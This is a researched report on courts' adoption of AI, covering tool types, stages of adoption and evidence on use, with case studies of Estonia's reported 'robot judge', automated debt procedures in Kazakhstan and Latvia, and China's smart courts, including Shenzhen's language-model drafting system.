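# How courts worldwide have adopted AI, and what this shows about cautious institutions

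## What it means for a court to adopt AI

Courts in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort incoming cases, transcribe hearings, search earlier rulings and help write documents. AI means computer systems that do work that normally takes human intelligence, usually by finding patterns in large amounts of data. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a body of the Council of Europe, keeps a public list of digital tools for the justice sector. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 tools on the list, most of them European, with 51 added in 2025. The older entries are largely ordinary digital tools, while the new ones lean heavily towards software that reads and writes text.

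A list of courts' AI tools doesn't define what counts as adopting one. Some listed tools have nothing to do with rulings, and a judge may use an unlisted chatbot to decide a hard point.

### The kinds of tool

A text classifier puts a document into one of a fixed set of categories. Its developers train it on thousands of old filings that court staff have labelled by type, such as debt, eviction or divorce, and it gives each new filing the label that fits best. It cannot write anything, and its typical mistake is to misfile a case.

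A risk score gives a judge a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or reoffend, based on how often past defendants with similar records did so. Criminal courts use these scores in decisions on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) separate three questions about them: whether a score predicts well, whether it predicts better than a judge would, and what judges do after seeing it. They find substantial gaps in what is known about how judges respond, which matters because even a very accurate score changes nothing if judges ignore it.

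Classifiers and risk scores both assess new cases using patterns from old ones. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) calls this predictive AI and warns that it handles unprecedented situations badly. The paper contrasts it with generative AI, which produces new text. In courts, generative AI nearly always means a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that can summarise, answer questions and draft. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. An LLM builds its answer piece by piece from probabilities it learned in training, so it can answer the same question differently on different days. It can also hallucinate, meaning it presents invented material as fact. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) count both a summary that contradicts the original contract and a precedent that no court ever set as hallucinations.

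Retrieval-augmented generation reduces how often an LLM makes things up. The software first searches a document collection, such as a database of rulings, then passes what it finds to the LLM, which answers from those passages. A judge can open the passages to check the answer. The LLM can still make things up, since the search can miss the ruling that governs the case and the model can misread a ruling it is given.

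### One claim, from filing to appeal

Suppose a builder sues a customer over an unpaid invoice of 6,000 euros. The builder's lawyer files the claim on LexNET, the platform Spanish lawyers use to send documents to the courts. The platform's language software picks out the names and other identifying details in the filing and fills in the routing form that the lawyer would otherwise complete.

The court must then triage the claim, sorting it by type, topic or urgency before a judge considers it. A classifier can label the claim as a debt case, assign it to the small-claims track and group it with similar cases. It can also flag that the same dispute is already before another court, or that the builder has sued too late. Ferrari and colleagues rate those flags as low-risk and the choice of track as moderate-risk. Of the 51 tools that CEPEJ added in 2025, 14 do this general kind of work.

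Next the customer has to be told of the claim, and the court has to find a hearing date. Software can copy the names, dates and sums from the filing into a standard letter. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) lists notices and scheduling among the suitable uses for American judges, and five of its six authors are judges. Ordinary template software can do much of this, and CEPEJ's guidelines call for courts to try conventional technology before generative AI.

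The customer replies that the tiles came loose within a month and that nothing is owed. Someone must now look up the law on defective work. Similar-case recommendation, software that shows a judge similar earlier rulings, can find a dozen loose-tile judgments in seconds, and a retrieval-augmented chatbot can summarize what they have in common. Ferrari and colleagues put the use of similar rulings as models in their high-risk group because it begins to approach the judge's own job. Unlike a list of precedents to consult, a model ruling suggests how to decide the case.

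At a hearing, speech recognition can produce a transcript, and translation software can help if one side speaks another language. Dixon and colleagues would allow these transcripts and translations only as unofficial or preliminary versions.

An LLM can then help draft the judgment by summarising the pleadings, laying out a timeline, matching each of the customer's answers to the argument it addresses, and proposing wording. One Bulgarian tool on CEPEJ's list generates draft judicial acts from case law that judges selected. Chat-TF, a Swiss tool, removes the names from a query, sends it to an outside chatbot and puts the names back into the reply. In *AI in Chambers* (2025), Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, tells colleagues that a generative tool may "help us write, but it cannot decide for us".

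Researchers have also tested whether software could decide cases. *Judge AI* (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, a war crimes case that a group of human judges had decided in an earlier study. The case came in four versions, with a stronger or weaker precedent and a more or less sympathetic defendant. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges did and ignored the sympathy, so it resembled the law students in the study more than the judges. A war crimes case is far from a judge's normal work, and the follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a different experiment and a newer model, GPT-5. This time neither the model nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party, and the judges again paid little attention to the law. The researchers doubt that progress in AI will settle whether following precedent more strictly makes someone a better judge,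 since legal scholars have argued over that for centuries. Both experiments also used written materials, so they show little about deciding which party is telling the truth. In actual courts, humans still decide cases, at least formally, and CEPEJ has had no reports of fully automated decisions without human supervision.

If the customer loses and appeals, software can check that the appeal meets the formal requirements before a judge reads it. Once the case is over, another tool can remove the parties' names so the court can publish the ruling. Eleven of the tools added in 2025 do this.

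### From announcement to reliance

A tool that could serve at any of these steps may be anywhere between a press release and daily use.

| Stage | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A ministry, court or vendor has said that a tool is coming | A press release or news story |
| Piloted | A few courts are trying it, usually for a fixed time | A pilot report |
| Available | Staff can open it if they wish | Licences, or an entry in an inventory |
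| Used | Some staff have tried it on real cases | A survey asking who has ever used it |
| Used often | It is part of the working week | Usage logs, or a survey asking how often |
| Relied on for the outcome | The result of a case rests on what the tool produced | A comparison of similar cases with and without it |

Deployment means regular use in a court's work, so a tool that is merely available to staff does not qualify. Italy has recently moved one tool from piloted to available. Its Ministry of Justice ran a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant built on LLMs, and the council that governs Italian judges then granted it access to court documents, according to *Justice*, a publication of the Italian financial newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. This does not show how many Italian judges use it. CEPEJ's list marks most tools as operational and a significant number as pilots, which is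 enough to assess the first three stages but not the last three.

Three measures describe a court's use of AI once it has begun. Breadth is how many people use a tool, frequency is how often they use it, and depth is how close the use comes to deciding the case. A court where every clerk runs transcription software daily scores high on breadth and frequency but low on depth. Depth can also be high when the other two are low, as when a single judge asks a chatbot, once, whether the customer should win.

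Most published figures measure how widely courts use AI, not how deeply. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 60 per cent of 112 responding US federal judges had used at least one AI tool in judicial work, and 30 per cent had used one for legal research. In these figures, a judge who tried a tool once counts the same as one who uses it every day. When CEPEJ surveyed its member states in October 2025, 46 per cent of the 33 that replied confirmed that their courts used generative AI, though use by a single court might be enough for a yes. As for depth, respondents to the CEPEJ survey mostly mentioned summaries and editing, and none reported using generative AI to estimate legal outcomes in numbers.

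Depth is the hardest of the three to observe because it depends on the user as much as on the tool. A summary of the pleadings is a shallow aid to a judge who also reads them, but it determines how a judge who reads nothing else understands the case. Judges may not notice that they are accepting a machine's answers uncritically, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

### Institutional tools and personal use

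An institutional tool is an AI system that a court or judicial council builds, buys or approves for its staff, such as Assis, which the state court of Rio de Janeiro developed to help its judges. Personal use is a judge or clerk using a chatbot on their own initiative, with or without permission. Copilot can fit either category, since a court may provide it under contract or a judge may use the free version on their phone.

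A court that signs a contract for an AI tool can keep logs, train its staff and forbid the supplier to train on court files. A judge who pastes the builder's claim into a free chatbot may be sending the parties' data to a company abroad, and leaves the court no record of it. CEPEJ calls unauthorised use of public tools "shadow AI". A judge with a phone can start using AI daily without any announcement or pilot, and in many places this kind of use seems to have come before official adoption. In a 2023 survey by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, up to 44 per cent of judges and other court professionals had used AI for work, while 9 per cent said that their organisation had issued guidelines. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), by the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, cites both figures as a reason for judiciaries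 to govern their own use of AI.

### Why courts count as cautious

Much of courts' caution about AI comes from the requirement that judges give reasons. The losing party is entitled to know why they lost, and a probability from a machine explains very little. Satterthwaite also reports a UNESCO concern that when a system proposes a result, judges may start writing to justify departing from it instead of explaining their decision.

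Dixon and colleagues say judges are also responsible for anything issued in their name. Many court policies turn this into a human-decides rule, which requires a human judge to make, sign and answer for the decision. Dixon and colleagues warn of a danger specific to courts, that a judge who takes advice from a chatbot may be relying on information that neither side has had a chance to rebut.

An appeal also exposes a judge's mistake to a higher court, in public, but the mistake stands until then. "When judges do it, it becomes the law," Schlegel says in the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, comparing judges' errors with lawyers'.

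Finally, judges are protected from orders. International standards require that they decide free of pressure from anyone. CEPEJ's guidelines apply this principle to software, so judges never have to use it, follow its output, or justify departing from it. A ministry can therefore buy a tool that judges don't use. But the same protection makes it hard to supervise how judges use chatbots in chambers, so independence probably slows the adoption of institutional tools more than personal use.

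Courts are also under pressure to adopt AI, because people have a right to a hearing without unreasonable delay and a large backlog of unresolved cases puts that right at risk. It is not clear that courts are much slower to adopt AI than the rest of the state. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI across functions* reviewed 200 uses of AI in government and found that adoption was fragmented and uneven, and that use of generative AI was still limited.

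### The evidence and its biases

Press reports favour new developments and tend to blur the difference between announcing a system and deploying it. Official statistics and inventories cover what courts have built or bought, but the counts are uneven because some countries list every module of a system separately. Survey results depend on who replies and what judges will admit. Published judgments reveal chatbot use only when judges disclosed it or made errors that exposed it. Field trials measure effects best, but they usually run for a short time in a few willing courts. The long record of earlier court technology concerns simpler tools. Efficiency figures often come from sellers. For example, the claim that some systems cut processing time by more than half, which Ferrari and colleagues repeat, comes from a case study on IBM's website.

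## Press reports of robot judges: Estonia's story checked against the record

Perhaps the most repeated press story about AI in courts comes from Estonia, a Baltic country of 1.3 million people with an unusually digital government. On 25 March 2019, the magazine WIRED reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for small claims. Almost three years later, the country's Ministry of Justice denied it. Other writers retold the story, some describing the plan as a pilot, and people kept repeating it after the denial.

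### How a request became a pilot

The legal news site Legal Cheek summarised WIRED's report in *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*. According to the summary, justice officials had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design a system that would decide disputes worth less than €7,000 by analysing the legal documents and other relevant information. A party could appeal the decision to a human judge. The project was at an early stage, and a pilot on contract disputes was to follow. Even if every detail was right, Estonia had only asked for a design, which barely reaches the announced stage, the lowest stage of adoption.

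Velsberg's involvement made the story credible, since a chief data officer should know what the government is building. But the Ministry of Justice was responsible for the courts, and it later contradicted the report.

The claim became stronger within weeks. On 10 April 2019, Law360 Canada published Tara Vasdani's column *Estonia set to introduce 'AI judge' in small claims court*. The column described a request for help with a design, as WIRED had, but its headline presented the request as a coming launch.

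*Your Honor, AI*, in the Harvard International Review, went further and said that the ministry and Velsberg had "developed and piloted" the software during 2019. The article opens with a tenant who sues a landlord for $5,000 and expects to plead before a judge, which it says would happen almost anywhere except Estonia. It later calls the same system a "proposal" that the ministry hopes will clear its small claims. The article names no Estonian court that ran the pilot and no case that the software decided.

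HackerNoon's *Artificial intelligence on making court decisions* describes the small claims as "minor offenses", meaning crimes that cause less than €7,000 of damage, and says the machine may rule on them alone. This turns civil disputes, such as one over a builder's invoice, into criminal matters. Each retelling kept the €7,000 figure, which makes the later versions look more careful than they are.

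### The denial and what it leaves open

On 16 February 2022 the ministry published *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, which called the WIRED article misleading and said that the Estonian public sector had never had such a project "or even an ambition" for one. The ministry was looking for ways to automate steps in court procedure, including some procedural decisions. It also planned to automate the order for payment, a simplified procedure for collecting undisputed debts, and thought this procedure could become "autonomous". It listed only two software projects that used machine learning, one to transcribe hearings and one to remove personal data from rulings.

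The ministry's statement is better evidence of what it was building than a magazine article, but the ministry is an interested party, and a public relations adviser signed the statement. The ministry's claim about ambition is probably too strong. In 2020 Villu Kõve, the chief justice of Estonia's Supreme Court, said it could not be ruled out that AI would resolve some standard matters from start to finish, with people stepping in only for disputes or appeals. The payment-order plan also resembles the robot judge in some ways, since it involves small sums and little human work. The ministry did not say whether WIRED had heard a garbled account of that plan, and nobody has published a record of what the ministry's officials asked Velsberg to do.

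The evidence is much clearer that no such system ever heard a case. In *Robot judge*, the Estonian law firm Ellex states that Estonia uses no AI judges and points to a constitutional obstacle, the principle that only human judges may exercise judicial power. *Estonia* (2026), by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, surveys AI in the country's justice system as of March 2026 and lists nothing like the robot judge reported in 2019.

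### The story after its correction

The Harvard International Review article, which predates the ministry's denial, still reports that the pilot took place. It remains online without a correction.

*A Maslow-Inspired Hierarchy of Engagement with AI Model* (2025), which ranks organisations by how fully they have taken up AI, uses Estonia's government as a case study. It cites the ministry's 2022 statement for "the rejection of a proposed 'robot judge'", which it treats as an ethical check that kept final decisions with humans. But the ministry had said that there was no project, not that Estonia had considered one and turned it down. The error matters to the paper's argument, because the rejection of a proposal that never existed cannot show that a safeguard worked.

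| Version | Claim about the robot judge | Stage of adoption claimed |
|---|---|---|
| WIRED, March 2019, as Legal Cheek retold it | Officials asked for a design | Announced, at most |
| Headline on Vasdani's column, April 2019 | Estonia will introduce it | Announced |
| Harvard International Review, undated | Estonia developed and piloted it | Piloted |
| HackerNoon, undated | It may decide minor offences alone | Relied on for the outcome |
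| Estonian Ministry of Justice, February 2022 | It never existed, even as a project | None |
| *A Maslow-Inspired Hierarchy of Engagement with AI Model*, 2025 | Estonia rejected a proposal for it | Announced, then dropped |

### What Estonian courts run

Estonia does have a court procedure in which software produces binding orders, and it handles tens of thousands of cases a year. A creditor who is owed up to €8,000 enters the claim on e-File, the national portal for court documents. Software at one department of Pärnu County Court prepares a payment order from the parties' entries. Staff still check that the court has jurisdiction and make sure the documents reach the debtor. If the debtor doesn't object, the creditor can enforce the order like a judgment. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice notes that the official description does not expressly tell the parties that a computer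 helps produce the initial decision.

In 2025 the courts dealt with 34,866 payment-order matters in 60 days on average, according to figures from Külli Luha, an analyst at the justice ministry. Of these, 932 were for alimony and the rest were debt claims. The courts granted 63 per cent of the debt claims and moved 22 per cent to ordinary proceedings, the usual route when a debtor objects. They dismissed or closed the others. Ordinary lawsuits that went to a decision on the merits took 385 days, but much of the difference arises because those are the cases people contest.

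This procedure goes further than most court software because it produces the order itself. But it probably isn't AI in any useful sense. It fills in an order from a form, and the ministry left it off its 2022 list of machine-learning projects. It also suits only cases where there is nothing to weigh, and Estonian judges have found that it was handling cases that needed a judge's assessment.

Those were consumer loans. A court has to check that the lender lent responsibly, but the payment-order procedure has no stage at which a judge compares the evidence with the facts. Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of Harju District Court, told Estonia's public broadcaster that "we're just creating more debtors". ERR News reported in *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* that the courts had agreed to stop handling these claims through the procedure for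 the time being. Consumer credit claims fell 58 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to Luha's figures, and the courts' decision probably explains a good part of the fall. Courts can cut back automation for purely legal reasons, even when the software works as well as before.

Both machine-learning projects on the ministry's list are now in regular use. Salme, a speech recognition system, transcribes hearings nationwide with a delay of a few seconds, after someone records who is present. Its reported accuracy is about 92 per cent, so clerks check and correct the text. If accuracy is measured per word, roughly one word in twelve is wrong. Krat removes personal data from judgments. Early on it misidentified names, addresses and identity numbers, and court staff had to check its work, but its error rate has since fallen.

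The courts are still testing their newer tools, an assistant that summarises a single document and a pilot system that labels court documents and extracts key facts from crime reports. In the second phase of their development plan for 2024 to 2030, AI would manage simpler procedures, analyse evidence and help draft decisions in standardised cases, with judges keeping final responsibility. In 2026 the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, passed an act to speed up the courts by more traditional means: simpler procedures for easy cases, more specialised judges and higher fees.

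It is not known how many Estonian judges use chatbots on their own initiative. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found no reports of judges informally drafting judgments with AI. But in July 2025 Viljar Peep, who manages judicial reform at the ministry, said that "nobody really knows" how legal professionals use freely available AI tools, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that judges don't use them this way.

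### Four checks, applied to Kazakhstan and Latvia

Estonia's payment orders can be checked in four ways that its reported robot judge could not. Chapter 49 of the Code of Civil Procedure permits them. On who signs, the ministry says that automatically generated documents need no signature. The courts publish how many cases they handle, and a debtor can object. The same checks work on any claim that AI is deciding court cases.

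Kazakhstan's Supreme Court openly uses the word "robot". In *Digital transformation of the judicial system*, its chairman, Aslambek Mergaliyev, describes how the robot handles requests to bar a debtor from leaving the country. It checks that the debt is above a legal threshold and that the debtor received proper notice. The request succeeds if both are true and fails otherwise. The robot drafts the ruling within a minute and a judge signs it. Courts use similar software for alimony orders and, since August 2024, for administrative offences where nobody contests the evidence.

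Kazakhstan added a provision to its Code of Civil Procedure that allows an information system to prepare drafts. Orda.kz's *Supreme Court Chair Meets with President Toqayev* gives Mergaliyev's figure for 2024 as 665,000 of two million "cases and materials". "Materials" can include routine requests such as travel bans, so the figure does not mean that robots handled a third of all lawsuits. Mergaliyev does not explain how a debtor can challenge one of these rulings.

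A judge's signature satisfies the rule that a human must decide, but by Mergaliyev's own account, the judge in a travel-ban case does not weigh evidence or interpret law. The judge's remaining job is to catch the robot's mistakes. The share of drafts that judges refuse or change would show how often they do this, but Mergaliyev does not report it.

Kazakhstan also has software that comes closer to what people usually mean by AI. Since December 2023 its courts have had a system that compares rulings, flags anomalies and predicts the outcome of civil cases. Mergaliyev credits one of its modules with helping to bring settlements in the capital's court to more than 56 per cent of disputes, but does not give the earlier rate. Silk Way TV's *Judge's digital assistant rollout nears completion in Kazakhstan* reports that a newer assistant, which also predicts outcomes, has been tested in Astana and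 three regions and does not replace judges. The large case count comes from the robot that follows fixed rules, so it does not measure how often judges rely on predictions.

Latvia, Estonia's southern neighbour, has gone further in law. On 21 May 2026 its parliament, the Saeima, changed the Civil Procedure Law so that courts can decide certain simple debt cases automatically, with no judge assessing each one. According to the Saeima's announcement, *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated* (2026), the debt must not exceed €15,000, and documents such as a contract or an invoice must support it. Debtors have 30 days to object, up from 14, and either the court or a party can start the correction of an error. The announcement has no case count because it came before the change took effect on 1 July.

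Latvia's law comes close to permitting fully automated decisions, which CEPEJ had no reports of. But the Saeima, Latvia's parliament, refers to automation, never to AI, and notes that judges already decided these cases by criteria fixed in the law. The old procedure left judges very little to decide, which is probably why parliament was willing to remove them from it.

### What a press report can establish

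A news story can be good evidence of an intention if it names the person who holds it and that person has the power to act on it. WIRED's article met the first condition better than the second. Retellings add almost no evidence, however many there are. The later versions of Estonia's story seem to go back to the same article, so a reader who counted them as separate confirmations would have grown more confident as the claim became less accurate. Headlines about AI judges in China need the same care, as do forecasts that treat the dates of such headlines as dates of adoption.

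Press reports are weak evidence that a court uses a system, and they cannot show how far judges depend on it. Evidence of use should include the name of a court, a legal basis and a count of cases. Evidence of dependence also requires a record of what judges do with the output. A lack of headlines does not show that courts aren't changing. In 2022, when the ministry was still answering questions about a robot judge that did not exist, payment orders made up about half of Estonia's civil cases.

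## Official statistics: China's smart courts

China's courts publish far more numbers about their AI than Estonia's do. The Supreme People's Court, the country's highest, reports every year to the national legislature, city courts issue white papers, and a state research academy rates the courts' computer systems. Most of these figures are case counts for named courts, which the stories about a robot judge never included. But the figures come largely from the bodies that built or paid for the tools, and they more often cover what courts have installed than how judges use it.

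### How the programme grew

China began its push to bring AI into the whole legal system in 2016, according to *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026). In the courts, this push was called "smart courts". In 2023, the Supreme People's Court told the legislature that intelligent technology had made Chinese justice stand out globally, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *'Intelligent courts' highlight of Chinese judiciary* (2023).

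Three years later, in its March 2026 report to the legislature, the court gave a less flattering account (最高人民法院, 2026). It explained that courts in different places had each built their own information systems, which neither connected nor shared data. It plans to have every court handle its cases on a single national platform, called "one network". By then, eight regional court systems had piloted the platform for more than six months, and courts across the country had begun trial runs. The two accounts can both be true, since people may be able to do everything online and still have to switch between platforms. But the linking of all courts, which outsiders often take as the programme's starting point, is still under way.

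China Judgments Online, a public database of court decisions, came much earlier. It holds almost 160 million decisions, according to *AI for China's Courts*, an analysis by Sprick, a scholar of Chinese law at the University of Cologne, and gave developers an enormous stock of text for training AI. Courts posted 19.2 million documents there in 2020, about 5 million in 2023 and nearly 11 million in 2025. In January 2024 the Supreme People's Court also opened a library of judgments that only court staff can search. Outside researchers therefore see less of the courts' work than the courts do, which makes it harder for them to measure what AI has changed.

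### Similar cases and suggested sentences

A phone app from a court in Yili, Xinjiang, recommends similar cases to judges. The judge loads a document from the case, and the app turns its key information into tags. The judge then picks the tags that matter and gets the relevant rulings without having to think up search terms. Inner Mongolia's high court has a tool that also compiles a report of similar cases, legal provisions that may apply and any other cases involving the same parties. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025), part of an Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice, describes both tools.

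Up to this point the software is a search engine. It comes closer to deciding the case when it also calculates something from the rulings it finds. In some courts, a judge sentencing a drunk driver selects factors from a list, such as the blood alcohol level and the cost of the damage, and the software shows the average sentence in similar past cases. The judge may disregard this average. A district court in Shandong province introduced sentencing software as early as 2006.

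Jiangsu province's high court uses the same kind of prediction to check judges rather than advise them. Its platform predicts a sentence from the facts in the case file and compares it with the one the judge chose. If the gap exceeds a fixed threshold, the platform issues a warning. A fifteen-month sentence, for example, would be 50 per cent above a prediction of ten months. The strength of this check depends largely on whether the warning reaches only the judge or also the judge's superiors, which the Oxford survey does not make clear.

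Shanghai built the most ambitious system for criminal cases, known as 206. The city's high court developed it with iFlyTek, a Chinese technology company. More than 400 officials from the courts, the prosecution service and the police advised about 300 iFlyTek staff on the legal standards to put into the code. The first aim was to prevent wrongful convictions that resulted from weak or illegal evidence, so the software checks that the file contains all the required evidence. A Shanghai police officer said in 2019 that the system had made it impossible for police to fabricate or omit evidence. The claim about omission is plausible because a checklist can find a missing document, but it can't easily detect a false one.

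The 206 system also recommends similar cases and sentences. Wu and Lin, who had data from Shanghai's prosecution service, describe software that weighs more than 50 variables, including the suspect's job history and whether the victim has forgiven them. Cases with AI assistance took 23 per cent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 per cent of the sentences prosecutors recommended with AI support, compared with 65.6 per cent of those recommended without it.

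These are some of the few Chinese figures that compare cases with and without a tool, but they may not isolate its effect. If prosecutors use the system mostly for routine thefts, those cases would have gone faster anyway. The higher acceptance rate may mean that the AI helps prosecutors propose better sentences, or that judges are looking at the same recommendation, since the 206 system serves both.

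Wu and Lin's fieldwork gives some support to the second explanation. They found that prosecutors who saw the recommended number first found it very hard to depart from, even when the case seemed to call for a different one. Prosecutors may also show the prediction to defendants while negotiating a guilty plea, which can shape the outcome before a judge is involved. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that anyone is using it.

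### The Shenzhen workflow

Shenzhen, a technology hub of about 18 million people, went further by using a language model in the ordinary work of judging. Its intermediate court started the project with a Chinese AI company in 2023 and assigned 11 judges to it full-time. They worked much like product managers, according to Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has studied the system from its early stages. Liu gave this account in *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an interview with the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经).

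The developers broke a judge's work into five stages and 85 procedures and asked which of them software could help with. The dates and functions come from 吴 (2026), *从辅助办案到数智原生*, a newspaper report on the court's September 2026 white paper. A claim like the builder's, over an unpaid invoice, would go through the system roughly as follows.

1. A module checks the builder's application to file the case. This part began trial operation in January 2024 and has since checked more than 1.3 million applications.
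2. The software extracts the parties, dates, sums and evidence from the electronic file and builds an index. The court says that reading which could take a whole day now takes tens of minutes in some situations. The judge checks and corrects the result.
3. Before the hearing, the software lists the points in dispute and drafts questions for the judge to ask. The court thinks this helps inexperienced judges most.
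4. During the hearing, the software analyses what the two sides say and flags contradictions.
5. The judge reaches a preliminary decision.
6. The language model drafts the reasons for that decision, using retrieval-augmented generation to find the relevant law.
7. The judge revises the draft and completes the judgment.

The civil and commercial version went live across the city on 28 June 2024, and versions for administrative and criminal cases followed. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, told Xinhua that the system had found discrepancies between loan agreements and that the resulting questions helped settle a long dispute in a single hearing.

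Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe this as arguably the first systematic use of a language model by a court to write judicial opinions. They expect judges to keep deciding cases before the model drafts the opinion, however good AI becomes, because judges will still have to answer for the decision. Liu gave Yicai another argument, that AI cannot yet weigh evidence, but this one is weaker because progress in AI could overturn it.

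Having judges decide before the model drafts the reasons has a drawback. Judges who have to write out their own reasons sometimes find that they don't hold up. The model weakens that test because it will produce a well-organised argument for whatever the judge has decided, which makes a mistaken first impression look stronger. Liu and Li tested this on real judges and got mixed evidence. Deciding first is also less of a safeguard than it sounds, because the software has already picked out the facts and disputed points before the judge decides.

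### Faxin, the Supreme People's Court's own model

In November 2024 the Supreme People's Court introduced its first language model, Faxin. According to Sprick, its training data came from four collections that the court system controls: China Judgments Online, a smaller library of selected and edited cases, a database of laws and legal writing, and an internal website where court staff answer one another's legal questions. The court's publishing house manages the project. A laboratory at Tsinghua University built the model with ModelBest, a company with roots at the university. ModelBest's investors include Huawei, the city governments of Beijing and Shenzhen, and the state-owned liquor maker Kweichow Moutai. The first version of Shenzhen's system probably didn't run on Faxin, because it went live five months earlier and, according to Liu, started from a leading Chinese model of the time.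 However, the Oxford survey lists the Supreme People's Court's model as its basis.

Faxin has to meet political requirements as well as legal ones. National rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "Socialist Core Values", the Communist Party's official list of virtues. The Supreme People's Court's policy applies those values to every stage of developing and using judicial AI. A 2024 technical standard turns these values into categories of forbidden content, including anything that harms national unity. Faxin is marketed as having a "correct political orientation".

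It is unclear how this affects ordinary rulings. Many cases are about loans, sales or divorces, where politics seldom comes up. Sprick worries more about politically sensitive cases and hard value judgments, in which a judge may be glad to share responsibility with a machine. This is plausible, but Sprick gives no example of it happening.

Sprick also reports results from LawBench, a test of language models on Chinese law. The models did very well at predicting sentences and calculating criminal damages, but much worse at citing the right article of a statute or applying it. Liu, by contrast, says the Shenzhen system hardly ever invents statutes, and that many of its users agree. Its retrieval step may explain the difference. Faxin has no public LawBench result.

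### What 97, 98 and 91 per cent measure

Sprick, citing the *Report on Informatization Development of Chinese Courts* (2023), writes that more than 97 per cent of Chinese courts had software that automatically suggests similar cases, 98 per cent had generative AI and 91 per cent had sentencing tools. Sprick does not give the report's definitions or its method of counting. The report probably belongs to a series of evaluations by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body. China Daily's *Report issued on judicial digital advancement* (2023) describes one of these evaluations, in which the academy's Institute of Law rated courts nationwide on their systems for the previous year.

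The figure of 98 per cent is hard to believe if it refers to language models. If "2023" is the year of publication, the data may describe 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Even if the data are from 2023, they predate Shenzhen's launch in June 2024, which Liu and Li count as arguably a world first. The original category may have been the automatic generation of documents, which includes software that fills in templates. In that case the figure is almost no evidence of language model use.

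The other two figures are more credible, but they count courts, not judges. If 97 of 100 courts installed a tool, and two of the 50 judges in each of those courts used it, fewer than 4 per cent of all judges would be using it. Courts also had reasons to install software that judges might ignore. The Supreme People's Court had set a target for every court to use AI by the end of 2025, and the academy was rating the courts.

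The Supreme People's Court can publish figures on how often judges use a system. It says in its 2026 report that judges logged in to the internal question-and-answer website 7.38 million times in 2025, 15.4 per cent more than the year before. It gives no such figure for any AI tool.

Shenzhen publishes usage counts. By 31 August 2026 its system had helped to read the files in 609,000 cases, assisted at hearings 269,000 times and helped to draft 678,000 documents. According to the white paper, it had "deeply empowered" more than 700,000 cases. At the 2025 pace, Shenzhen's courts would have closed around 1.7 million cases in the 26 months since the launch, so the system was deeply involved in about 42 per cent of them. If about 29 per cent of Shenzhen's cases only enforce earlier rulings, as in the country as a whole, the system was deeply involved in roughly 60 per cent of the rest.

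That is heavy use, but well short of the 95 per cent of civil, commercial and administrative cases given in *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025), a Xinhua report reprinted by China Daily. The higher figure may include every case in which the software was used at all. The white paper's largest number, 35 million completed tasks, is the least informative. It works out at about 50 tasks for each deeply empowered case, and one click by a judge may set off several.

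### What judges say they do

Liu visited about twenty Shenzhen judges and developers between July and November 2024. Many judges resisted the system at first because learning a new way of working took effort, but most began to use it often after trying it. A senior judge who handles complex company cases valued its memory, because even careful notes can miss a detail in a large file.

Judges who handle small-loan cases remained uninterested in the system because such cases seldom need complicated reasoning. One judge found it unhelpful for both very simple and very complex cases, though some company-law judges disagreed about the complex ones. If small-loan judges are the least interested, the system may not be helping most where the backlog is largest, which is a reason for caution when courts credit it with closing more cases.

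Liu's account draws on twenty people in one city in the first months after a launch, so it can't represent the whole country. Liu also has ties to the Shenzhen court, as one of the two drafters of *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟 and 刘, 2026), a set of guidelines on AI agents for courts produced by a joint group that included the Shenzhen court. Still, Liu's account includes judges who ignore the system, which a promotional account would have left out.

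No national rule requires Chinese judges to consult AI on every case and justify any rejection of its advice, contrary to a 2022 press claim. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Field*, from December 2022, allow AI output to serve only as a reference. The small-loan judges in Shenzhen don't bother to use the system. It is also hard to see how anyone could have enforced such a rule nationwide in 2022, when the courts' systems weren't connected.

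The claim does resemble what happens in some places. The developers of the 206 system expected Shanghai to use it in all criminal cases, and Jiangsu's platform reacts when a judge departs from its prediction. A reader who knew only about those two places could easily have thought that judges nationwide had to obey such systems.

### The 744 cases

Shenzhen's best-known figure comes from the city court's announcement that each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 (Zheng, 2026). That is a 50 per cent rise from 495. The article's headline, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, presents this as an increase in speed, but judges who handle 50 per cent more cases in a year may be working faster, working longer or getting easier cases.

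The white paper gives 773,828 closed cases for 2025, which at 744 per judge implies about 1,040 judges. But China Daily reported in January 2025 that the city had 1,173 judges, who handled more than 700,000 cases a year, or "nearly 600" each. These numbers don't fit the court's baseline of 495 cases per judge, at which 1,173 judges would have closed only about 580,000. The size of the rise therefore depends on which official numbers are used.

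| Calculation | Cases per judge before | Cases per judge in 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court's announcement | 495 | 744 | 50% |
| The court's baseline, with the earlier count of 1,173 judges | 495 | 660 | 33% |
| China Daily's baseline | nearly 600 | 744 | about 25% |

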